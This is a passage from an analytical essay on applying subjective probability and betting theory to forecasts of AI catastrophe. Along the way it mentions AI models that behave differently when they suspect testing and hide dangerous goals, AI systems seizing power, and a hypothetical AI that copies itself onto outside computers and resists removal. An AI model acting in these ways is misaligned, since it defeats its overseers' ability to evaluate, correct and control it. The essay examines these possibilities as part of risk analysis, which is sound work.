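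A much longer record would reduce the disagreement, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the years were exchangeable. For an AI catastrophe, exchangeability would mean that one was as probable in 2017 as in 2026. Few people believe this, since no AI system in 2017 could have overpowered anybody. The ten years are then almost no evidence about a year with much more capable systems, so even the small changes in the bottom row of the table are too large.

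### Alike only within groups

In 1938 de Finetti extended his theory to cases he called partially exchangeable, which are alike within groups but not across them. For example, an engineer with valves from two factories may think that swapping two valves from the same factory makes no difference, but that swapping valves from different factories does.

The representation theorem then needs a separate rate for each group. If both series could go on indefinitely, her probability for a particular sequence with k failures in n valves from the first factory and j failures in m valves from the second is

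P = ∫∫ θ₁ᵏ(1 − θ₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ θ₂ʲ(1 − θ₂)ᵐ⁻ʲ dF(θ₁, θ₂).

F is now her joint distribution for the two rates, and it determines how much she learns about one factory from the other. If she is certain that the rates are equal, all the valves form a single series. If she thinks the rates are independent, testing a thousand valves from the first factory won't change her opinion of the second.

Successive AI models can be treated in the same way. Suppose she thinks that a model's rate of serious misbehaviour is either 1% or 20% per task, with equal probability. She watches an old model complete 30 tasks without trouble, which makes her almost certain that its rate is 1%. Her probability that a new model misbehaves on its first task depends on whether she thinks the two models share a rate:

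| Her probability that both models share one rate | Her probability that the new model misbehaves on its first task |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 10.5% |

(If the models don't share a rate, she assumes the old one's behaviour is no guide to the new one's.) Another thousand clean tasks by the old model would lower the middle figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because she already knows enough about the old model but lacks evidence about how similar the two are.

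Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) contains an argument of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a small group of customers in April. Anthropic reasoned that if its earlier models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, it would have seen warning signs, because those models could not reliably hide such goals. It had seen none, so it concluded that its way of building models probably doesn't produce them. But Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier releases had been, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. This moves the case down from the top row of the table, though Anthropic did not say how far.

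Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again used experience with earlier models to assess Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model. It also listed the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. If they do, the order of the generations would matter a great deal, and a clean record from small models would be poor evidence about a large one.

The small number of model generations also limits what anyone can learn. Five models may have handled hundreds of millions of conversations, but someone judging whether the sixth will turn out badly has closer to five cases than to that many. If she judged the generations exchangeable and started from a uniform prior, five good ones would still leave a probability of 1/7, or 14%, that the next would be bad. A different prior would give a very different figure, as it would when the cases are years.

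### Tests and real use

Developers test a model before releasing it, so they need to know whether its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to make anyone certain how it will behave elsewhere. Real users ask for things that testers didn't think of, and models in use interact with people and with one another.

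*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a model the institute tested often considered that it might be under test. If this affects a model's behaviour, test runs and real use are not exchangeable, even if the cases within each group are. More test runs would then make the model's behaviour in tests more predictable without settling how it behaves in real use.

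An expert needs a measure of how closely the two groups are linked. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had published little or nothing about how much the suspicion of being tested changes its latest model's behaviour. Without that measurement, an outsider doesn't know how much weight to give the company's test results.

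METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this gap when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

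This reasoning requires less similarity between tests and real use. If a model can't carry out a long and complicated plan in a test, it probably can't do so in real use either, whereas a model that could have carried out the plan but didn't might still do so later. The argument still assumes that the test measured the model's full ability, and it will no longer apply once models can carry out such plans.

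Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This second criticism matters because a clean result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced one too. Suppose an expert gives a 10% probability to a serious hidden problem. If the tests would reveal it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers her probability to 0.6%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, her probability falls only to 7.2%. The reviewers also had limited evidence, since they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

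### Does extinction by AI have a reference class?

AI that could overpower humanity can arrive for the first time only once, and no set of events that anyone has counted is an obvious match. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to base an estimate on. They accept that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has a single correct class. A coin toss closely resembles earlier tosses. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Comparisons are looser for wars and treaties, and they think any comparison for extinction by AI would be far looser still.

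They contrast AI with asteroids. No human has seen an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to sizes that nobody has observed. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests also help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture around the world. AI has no comparable curve that runs from small accidents to human extinction, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond.

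One of their readers pointed out that an analyst can calculate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them, and then judge what a defence would be worth. The AI risk would be much harder to estimate if nobody did anything about it, because making an AI system do what people want is part of making a product they will buy.

Besides using physics, analysts can estimate the probability of something that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures that engineers can observe. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, published in the United States in 1975, which did this for a catastrophic nuclear accident. Failures of pumps and valves have a reference class, even if meltdowns don't. But the method works only if engineers can list the important kinds of failure in advance, and an AI system that operates in open-ended surroundings may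 fail in ways that nobody has listed.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, had already defended using past cases to forecast events that look unique. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the eurozone. No country had left before, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. An event that seems to have no reference class may belong to several, each of which can help in making a forecast.

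Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those comparisons are far closer than any available for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

Rough calculations show how much the probability of catastrophe depends on the choice of reference class. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance below 0.01% that humans will be extinct by 2100. Farming and industry transformed the world without ending it, and with a uniform prior, those two cases give a 25% chance that a third transformation will end it. At least three other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, died out around the time our species spread into their lands. Scientists still argue about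 why, but a forecaster who sees AI as the next more capable species could count three extinctions in three cases and get 80% from the same prior. A forecaster who averaged the classes would have to choose their weights, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

De Finetti would have said that the expert does not need a class of like cases. Past cases may influence her price for a ticket, but so may an argument or her knowledge of engineering, and she can price a ticket on a unique event as coherently as one on a coin toss. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute this in principle, but they say they doubt the estimates are reliable and object to using them in public policy.

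De Finetti's reply shows that an expert can have a probability for a single event, but not why anyone else should share it. If two people both consider a long series of valves exchangeable, their forecasts will usually converge once they have observed enough valves. A single event provides no such series of observations, so one expert can stay at 1% and another at 50% without either making a mistake. To adopt the first expert's number, an outsider needs a reason to trust her judgement on this question, such as an argument he can check or a relevant record of success.

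### What survivors can observe

Even if developers build many systems powerful enough to overpower humanity, these wouldn't form an ordinary series of cases, because the first system to wipe us out would end the series. Anyone who looks back on the series will find no extinctions in it, however dangerous the systems were.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors' histories understate the risk of disasters that tend to kill everyone, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes half of 1,000 planets like ours, and the inhabitants survive on only a tenth of the planets it strikes. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have the disaster in their past. It would appear in about 9% of the inhabited planets' histories, although it struck 50% of the original planets. If it always killed everyone, it would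 appear in none of them.

On this view, our survival is no evidence that the risk is low, because we couldn't have observed anything else. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputed this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that this kind of bias doesn't affect estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record. Survivors will always see a record without such a catastrophe, but there are more likely to be survivors if the risk is low.

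De Finetti's called-off bets support Thomas's side for a risk that begins during our lifetimes. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly probability of extinction is either 0.1% or 20%, and finds the two equally plausible. Before the first year begins, she prices a bet on extinction in the eleventh year, which is void if humanity dies out sooner. Humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the first ten years at the lower rate and an 11% chance at the higher one, so her probability for the higher rate, given survival, is about 10%. She therefore prices the bet at about 2%, compared with 10% for a bet on extinction in the first year.

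Ten years later she is alive, and the condition of the bet has been met. She has learned nothing she hadn't already allowed for, so 2% is still the right price. If she now ignored her survival because she couldn't have observed anything else, she would raise the price to 10%. An opponent could have bought the called-off bet from her at the start for $2 per $100 and could now sell it back to her for $10.

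No human was around to give a probability for asteroid strikes in the distant past before they happened, and philosophers still disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that our species has survived to estimate its risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year, because at that rate we would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long. They argued that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the estimate much. The limit doesn't apply to AI, because no machine that could overpower us existed during those years.

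## Can a bet on an AI catastrophe be defined, settled and paid?

The bets described so far didn't specify who would settle them or how the winner would collect, and de Finetti's definition depends on both. A bet isn't definite if the two people can't agree afterwards whether the event happened, and when the prize would be worthless by the time it arrived, the price of the ticket doesn't measure belief.

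Some bets on AI meet both conditions fairly well. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that American output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner bet $240,000 that it won't. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Official statistics will settle the bet, and both sides expect to be alive to spend the money. The fast-growth side breaks even at a probability of 20%, because a 20% chance of winning $240,000 balances an 80% chance of losing $60,000.

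### What would count as a catastrophe?

Extinction is the easiest AI catastrophe to define. Any living person can confirm that it hasn't happened, although nobody could confirm that it had.

People would be alive to judge a bet on "permanent disempowerment", a phrase close to the one in the AI Impacts surveys. But if AI systems had been running the world for five years by 2040, nobody could yet tell whether humans would ever regain control. "Existential catastrophe" is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a judge would have to know what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

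The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in a project that brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not. It wanted a definition close to Ord's, but after several interviews with experts it still had no satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. It settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which it defined as either yearly world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars or a world population below 1 million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

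Output and population are observable. But nobody could settle a bet on a collapse in 2090 until the year 1,002,090.

The criteria also left out many of the outcomes people fear. One reader thought they covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He thought AI systems that seized power would probably make the economy grow very fast and keep some humans alive. They might take over peacefully, by gaining legal rights and then earning most of the world's wealth. Someone who shared his view and gave a 5% probability to a catastrophe that met the institute's definition would give about 20% to a takeover that ruined humanity's prospects.

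He suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is closer to what people mean by losing power, but it concerns what the systems could do rather than what they have done, so two honest judges might disagree about it for years.

Attributing a catastrophe to AI adds another difficulty. One survey asked researchers about any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

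Counting deaths avoids most of these disputes, which is one reason to prefer a threshold such as the death of 10% of humanity. But a bloodless takeover then doesn't count, however complete. A researcher who wants a bet that people can settle therefore has to accept a narrower event than the one she cares about, and should say so when she reports the price.

### When the condition fails

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe come with a condition, such as "if AI development is unimpeded". A called-off bet gives such a forecast a definite meaning. The buyer pays a price q for a ticket that pays $1 if development is unimpeded and a catastrophe follows. If something impedes development, she gets q back.

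She could get exactly the same payouts from two ordinary tickets, one that pays $1 if development is unimpeded (U) and a catastrophe happens (C), and one that pays q if development is impeded. If her prices are coherent, the called-off bet must cost the same as the pair:

q = P(C and U) + q × (1 − P(U)),

so q = P(C and U) / P(U).

If she gives 20% to unimpeded development and 4% to unimpeded development followed by catastrophe, her price must be 4/20, or 20 cents.

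With those figures, there is an 80% chance that she gets her money back and nobody learns whether 20 cents was a sensible price. A scoring rule would also give her much less reason to be careful. It applies only if the condition holds, so the expected penalty for any misreport is a fifth of what it would be for an unconditional forecast. An expert who is certain that governments will intervene can name any price for the "unimpeded" bet without expecting to lose money.

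A bet's condition needs to be defined as carefully as the catastrophe. In its 2026 panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% probability of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count as a restriction on initial release. If a bet had been conditional on "unimpeded" development, the two sides would have disagreed about whether the order voided it.

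### Observing fast progress and causing it

The same panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are prices for called-off bets, so they describe what an expert would believe on learning that progress had been slow or rapid. They do not necessarily show that speeding up AI would make a catastrophe five times as likely.

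Imagine an expert who thinks that the danger comes entirely from an arms race between great powers, and that the two powers are as likely as not to have one. A race makes rapid progress much more likely, but in her view the speed itself does no harm:

| | Probability of rapid progress | Risk of catastrophe, whatever the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 90% | 11% |
| No arms race | 10% | 1% |

If she learns that progress was rapid, she becomes 90% sure that there was a race, and her probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1%, or 10%. If she learns that progress was slow, it is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2%. These equal the panel's medians. But if a government sped up progress without affecting the chance of a race, her probability would stay at 6%.

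The difference between the two prices could also understate the harm of speeding up progress, if progress is rapid because making AI safe turns out to be easy.

Economists and bloggers have argued over this problem in debates about futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that governments choose policies by comparing the prices of called-off bets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-Un remains in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Traders would put the probability of an attack, given her election, at one third, although electing her would not cause one. Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's causal effect, which ordinary conditional prices don't supply.

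Hanson answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that traders can bet on what will happen if the decision is made at random. A random choice is unrelated to arms races or anything else that might cause a catastrophe, so the conditional price then measures the effect of the decision. This would work for a decision like delaying one company's release of a model by a month, but nobody can set the speed of AI research worldwide by lottery.

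An interviewer who suspects a hidden common cause can instead include it in the conditions. The expert above would give 11% for a race with rapid progress and 11% for a race with slow progress, which shows that she thinks rapid progress adds no risk. This works only if the interviewer and the expert think of the important common causes beforehand.

To explain their figures, both optimists and pessimists on the expert panel wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Part of the gap between 2% and 10% therefore probably reflects what they think faster progress would cause, but the institute would have to ask a different question to find out how much.

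### Forecasts that change the outcome

Baccelli (2015) remarks in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that a person who bets on an event is normally trying to profit from the outcome, not to change it. An expert who publishes a high probability of catastrophe, however, may be hoping to influence the outcome. Some of the panel's forecasters also thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into protecting people before anything killed 10% of humanity.

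An accurate forecast may still be possible. If the risk is 20% when nobody is worried, and falls by one percentage point for every point in the published forecast, then a forecast of 10% produces a risk of 10%. Publishing 20% would bring the risk down to zero.

An abrupt response is worse. Suppose the government does nothing if the forecast is below 10%, which leaves the risk at 20%, but cuts the risk to 1% if the forecast is 10% or more. Any forecast the expert publishes will be wrong. Her best choice under the Brier score is to publish exactly 10%, although she knows that the risk will then be 1%. The score is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

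She can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 20% if the government does nothing and 1% if it acts. Both can be accurate, but the outcome can test only one of them.

### Money that loses its value

Even with a perfect definition, the winner has to be able to use the prize. Let p be a person's probability of catastrophe, and let m be the value to her of an extra dollar in a catastrophe, as a fraction of its value otherwise. If she pays x for a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe, she gains 1 − x if it happens, which is worth only m(1 − x) to her, and loses x if it doesn't. The price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell satisfies

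pm(1 − x) = (1 − p)x,

so x = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

| Value of a dollar in the catastrophe (m) | Price if she believes 10% | Price if she believes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25¢ | 75¢ |
| 1 | 10¢ | 50¢ |
| 0.5 | 5.3¢ | 33¢ |
| 0.1 | 1.1¢ | 9.1¢ |
| 0 | 0¢ | 0¢ |

For extinction, m is zero, so anyone who isn't certain of extinction should price the ticket at zero. The top row describes a disaster that leaves survivors poor and desperate for money. Buyers would value the ticket as insurance and price it above their probability of the disaster.

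The growth bet has a mild form of the same problem. If explosive growth made MacAskill's side so rich that an extra dollar was worth half as much to them, they would break even at a 33% probability of such growth instead of 20%.

De Finetti recommended small stakes because the value of money varies with wealth, and a small bet makes little difference to anyone's fortune. Small stakes don't help here, because a cent is as useless after extinction as a million dollars. The interviewer's urn doesn't help either. Suppose the expert chooses between $1 if there is a catastrophe and $1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. The first option is worth pm to her. If a share r of the balls are red, the second is worth r(pm + 1 − p), because she could draw a red ball with or without a catastrophe. The two options are worth the same when r equals the distorted price found before.

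Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed these distortions in 1988. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) describes how the distortions affect lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If money doesn't have a constant value to the expert, even the lottery method reveals her true probability only when she has no other stake in the event. An AI researcher has her shares, career and life at stake in an AI catastrophe.

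No choice of bets can remove this difficulty. A person's choices depend on her probability for each outcome multiplied by the value she puts on the prize in that outcome, and we can infer only the product from her choices. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% probability and values a dollar in that outcome at a tenth of the usual amount will accept and refuse the same bets as someone who gives it a probability of about 1.1% and values the dollar in full.

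In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that this also affects Savage's theory, which yields a single set of probabilities only by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. They illustrated this with prizes in different currencies, and the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that raises the price of a tin of food from $1 to $10. Suppose a person gives the catastrophe a 10% probability and values food equally whether or not it happens. She will price a catastrophe ticket at 10% if it pays in tins and 1.1% if it pays in dollars. Both sets of prices are coherent, so an interviewer can't identify her probability without knowing which prize keeps its value for her, and he can't learn that from her choices among bets.

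### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way to bet on the end of the world, even though a prize paid afterwards would be worthless. Caplan, who thought the fear of AI fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. If it has, he will have had the use of the money beforehand.

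Caplan (2017) published the full terms, which are unusually careful. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if AI has taken everything else. He also wins if an AI ends the world because a human who controlled it wanted that. If everything looks normal, neither side may argue that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him. Caplan said he would happily have let the bet cover the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

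The arrangement is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. If Yudkowsky's probability of the end is p and the real interest rate is r, the money he expects to repay is worth 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)¹³ today. He breaks even when this equals $100:

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second loan, of $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 after inflation on the same date in 2030. Since this one lasts less than four years, the interest rate affects it much less:

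| Real interest rate | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet (as four years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

At a real interest rate of about 5.5%, the 2017 figure falls to zero, because $100 would double by 2030 without any bet. Caplan therefore described the first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Someone who would otherwise borrow at credit-card rates would gain by taking Caplan's $100, even if they were sure the world would survive.

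Default matters too, because a 10% chance that Yudkowsky doesn't pay lowers Caplan's expected return as much as a 10% chance that the world ends. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember to settle. The bet is also hard to enlarge, because Yudkowsky benefits only if he spends the money, and the more he spends, the less likely he is to have twice as much ready in 2030.

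The 2017 bet also doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probability was above 27%. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars the year before, while Caplan had never lost one. According to the terms, Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record to keep the world from ending. He said in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the probability. Colbourn's bet is better evidence of belief, since he accepted a real interest rate of about 19% a year.

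Caplan also remarks that he has never met anyone who feared AI and claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thinks such people should. This is a weak argument against someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade. Her chance of escaping the debt is about 1% a year, which would justify paying only about one percentage point more interest than she otherwise would. She might also want savings in case she survives. The argument is better against someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within four years, although a bank may not lend to him on any terms he would accept.

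### Prediction markets on extinction

On a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens ("yes") or if it doesn't ("no"), and observers often read the price of a "yes" ticket as a probability. A "yes" ticket on human extinction can never pay anyone, so even people who expect extinction have no reason to hold one, except to resell it at a higher price.

Sceptics may not push the price of a "yes" ticket to zero, because buying "no" tickets ties up their money. With interest at 4%, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today. If the market pays no interest, even someone certain that humanity will survive shouldn't pay more than 68 cents for a "no" ticket that pays a dollar in ten years. The matching "yes" ticket could then trade anywhere between nothing and 32 cents without offering her a profit, so we couldn't infer what traders believe from a price in that range.

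Asking the traders individually wouldn't necessarily help. Kadane and colleagues found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market at equilibrium. This happens because a cautious trader keeps buying or selling until another small trade no longer appeals to her. She would then name the market's price for a small extra bet, whatever she believes.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

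Bond markets involve far more money, and like Caplan's loan, they pay before the catastrophe. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected AI to kill everyone would save less, because they wouldn't be alive to spend their savings. With less money available to lend, real interest rates would rise. Investors who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, because they would need the money less. The paper's benchmark for this second case is economic growth above 30% a year.

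A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, combines the two effects:

r ≈ ρ + h + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In an earlier post, written when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

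As of March 31, 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks it is evidence against growth soon reaching 30% a year, but that it would be hard to infer 5% growth from interest rates.

The same caution applies to extinction. A 10% probability of extinction within a decade, close to Hubinger's figure, is about 1% a year. By the formula, it would raise the ten-year real rate by about one percentage point if investors generally shared it. Halperin says that long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation, so a one-point rise could easily go unnoticed. A 50% probability within a decade would add about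 seven points, which would be hard to miss. Today's rates are therefore evidence that investors put the probability well below 50%, but they give almost no indication of whether it is closer to 1% or 10%.

A large rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) presents a model in which "doom" and "bliss", a world without scarcity, affect asset prices identically, because investors stop caring about the payout in both cases. Ordinary borrowing also pushes rates up. A 2026 Reuters column linked rising long-term yields to AI spending and said that inflation from oil prices was adding to the rise.

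Other economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods worth saving for, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models investors who differ from one another. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. These objections are about growth and don't address the effect of extinction risk. But the new evidence in Chow and colleagues' paper is also mostly about growth, and it is less clear that people who fear extinction save less.

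*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi (revised July 2026), examined American government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. A simple reading of Chow and colleagues' theory predicts a rise in yields instead.

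In a simple version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to accept, because thirty such falls would add up to almost three percentage points a year, so investors must have started from a very high probability or kept raising it between releases. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody has yet turned their reaction into a probability of catastrophe.

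### Imaginary bets

An interviewer can learn more by asking about situations the expert will never face. Baccelli discusses a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that relies on such hypothetical preferences, and argues that any complete solution must use more than people's actual choices.

In a simple version, the interviewer asks an expert what she would pay for the $1 catastrophe ticket if a fair coin decided whether the catastrophe happened. She says 9.1 cents, or odds of 1 to 10. If money had kept its value, she would have offered odds of 1 to 1, so m must be a tenth. For the real catastrophe, she offers 1.1 cents, or odds of 1 to 90. Dividing those odds by m gives 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

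This works for a catastrophe that leaves survivors and some use for money. For extinction, both of her prices are zero, so their ratio is undefined. The interviewer then has to drop the prizes and ask her directly whether extinction by 2100 is more or less probable than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, ten of which are red.

Even if nobody could collect on a bet, the rules of probability still apply to an expert's answers, and bets that are called off if a condition isn't met still give conditional statements a definite meaning. But without a payout, she has no financial reason to think hard or be honest, and paying her for agreeing with other forecasters wouldn't reward her for being right. A researcher who wants to frighten governments or reassure investors can state any coherent figure without losing money.

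## Can forecasts of nearer events support the distant estimate?

Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will end humanity, but people can settle bets on events that would make this more or less likely. A researcher can choose an event C that anyone can check within a few years and that would change an expert's estimate of a catastrophe D, then ask the expert for three probabilities: that C happens, that D happens if C does, and that D happens if C doesn't. The last two are prices of bets on D that are called off if the condition about C isn't met.

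If the expert is coherent, her overall estimate is the weighted average of the two conditional ones (¬C means that C doesn't happen):

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(¬C) × P(D | ¬C).

Suppose an expert gives a probability of 5% to D, an AI catastrophe by 2100. Let C be the event that, by 2030, an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and runs there for a month despite its developer's efforts to remove it. She gives C a probability of 30% and says that if C happened, her estimate for D would be 12%. Cases with C therefore contribute 0.3 × 12%, or 3.6 percentage points, to her 5%. The other 1.4 points must come from the 70% of cases without C, so P(D | ¬C) has to be 1.4/0.7, or 2%.

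If she says 5% for that case too, out of habit, her answers imply an overall risk of 7.1%, and she has to change one of them. She also can't give D a probability above 16.7% if C happens, because 16.7% would already account for her overall 5%, even if there were no risk without C.

Researchers can use the logarithmic score to measure how much she would learn about D from C. An expert who believes and reports a probability p expects a penalty of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.199 for 5%. Once she knows whether C happened, her expected penalty is 0.367 if her probability is now 12%, or 0.098 if it is now 2%. The weighted average of these is 0.179, so learning about C removes about 10% of her expected penalty, while learning whether D happens would remove all of it.

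### Expecting to become more worried

Many people became more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In an essay that year, Carlsmith asked whether they should have been worried already. The change made sense if the model surprised them, but someone who expects AI to keep improving should account for that improvement before seeing it.

He imagined a person who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then still in the future, would be "scary smart". She put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so her overall figure was 42%. She would probably become more worried, because her estimate had an 80% chance of rising by eight percentage points, but it also had a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change was zero. A coherent person can predict which way her estimate will probably move, but she can't expect it to rise on average.

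An expert's current probability must equal the average she expects of her later estimates, which limits how likely she can think a large rise is. If her probability is p and she gives a chance q to its later reaching x times p, that average is at least q × xp, so q can't exceed 1/x. Someone at 5% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith applied the rule to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad could give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raised his estimate to 0.2%.

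Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake himself. His 2021 report put the overall risk at 5% and the probability of the first step at 65%, which together implied a risk of only about 8% if highly capable AI systems arrived. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest if he faced machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

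Even a sceptic can predict a small rise in their own estimate. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. If there isn't one, there will be a sign to that effect further down the river. You think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so you put your risk of death at 8%. You will probably see no sign there and raise your estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but not very dangerous should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches, but not to jump to 50%.

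An opponent can exploit a person whose reactions he foresees better than she does. Suppose she thinks she would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart, so she agrees to sell him, in that event, a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she is shaken and raises her estimate to 50%. The opponent buys the ticket for $30 and sells it back to her for $50.

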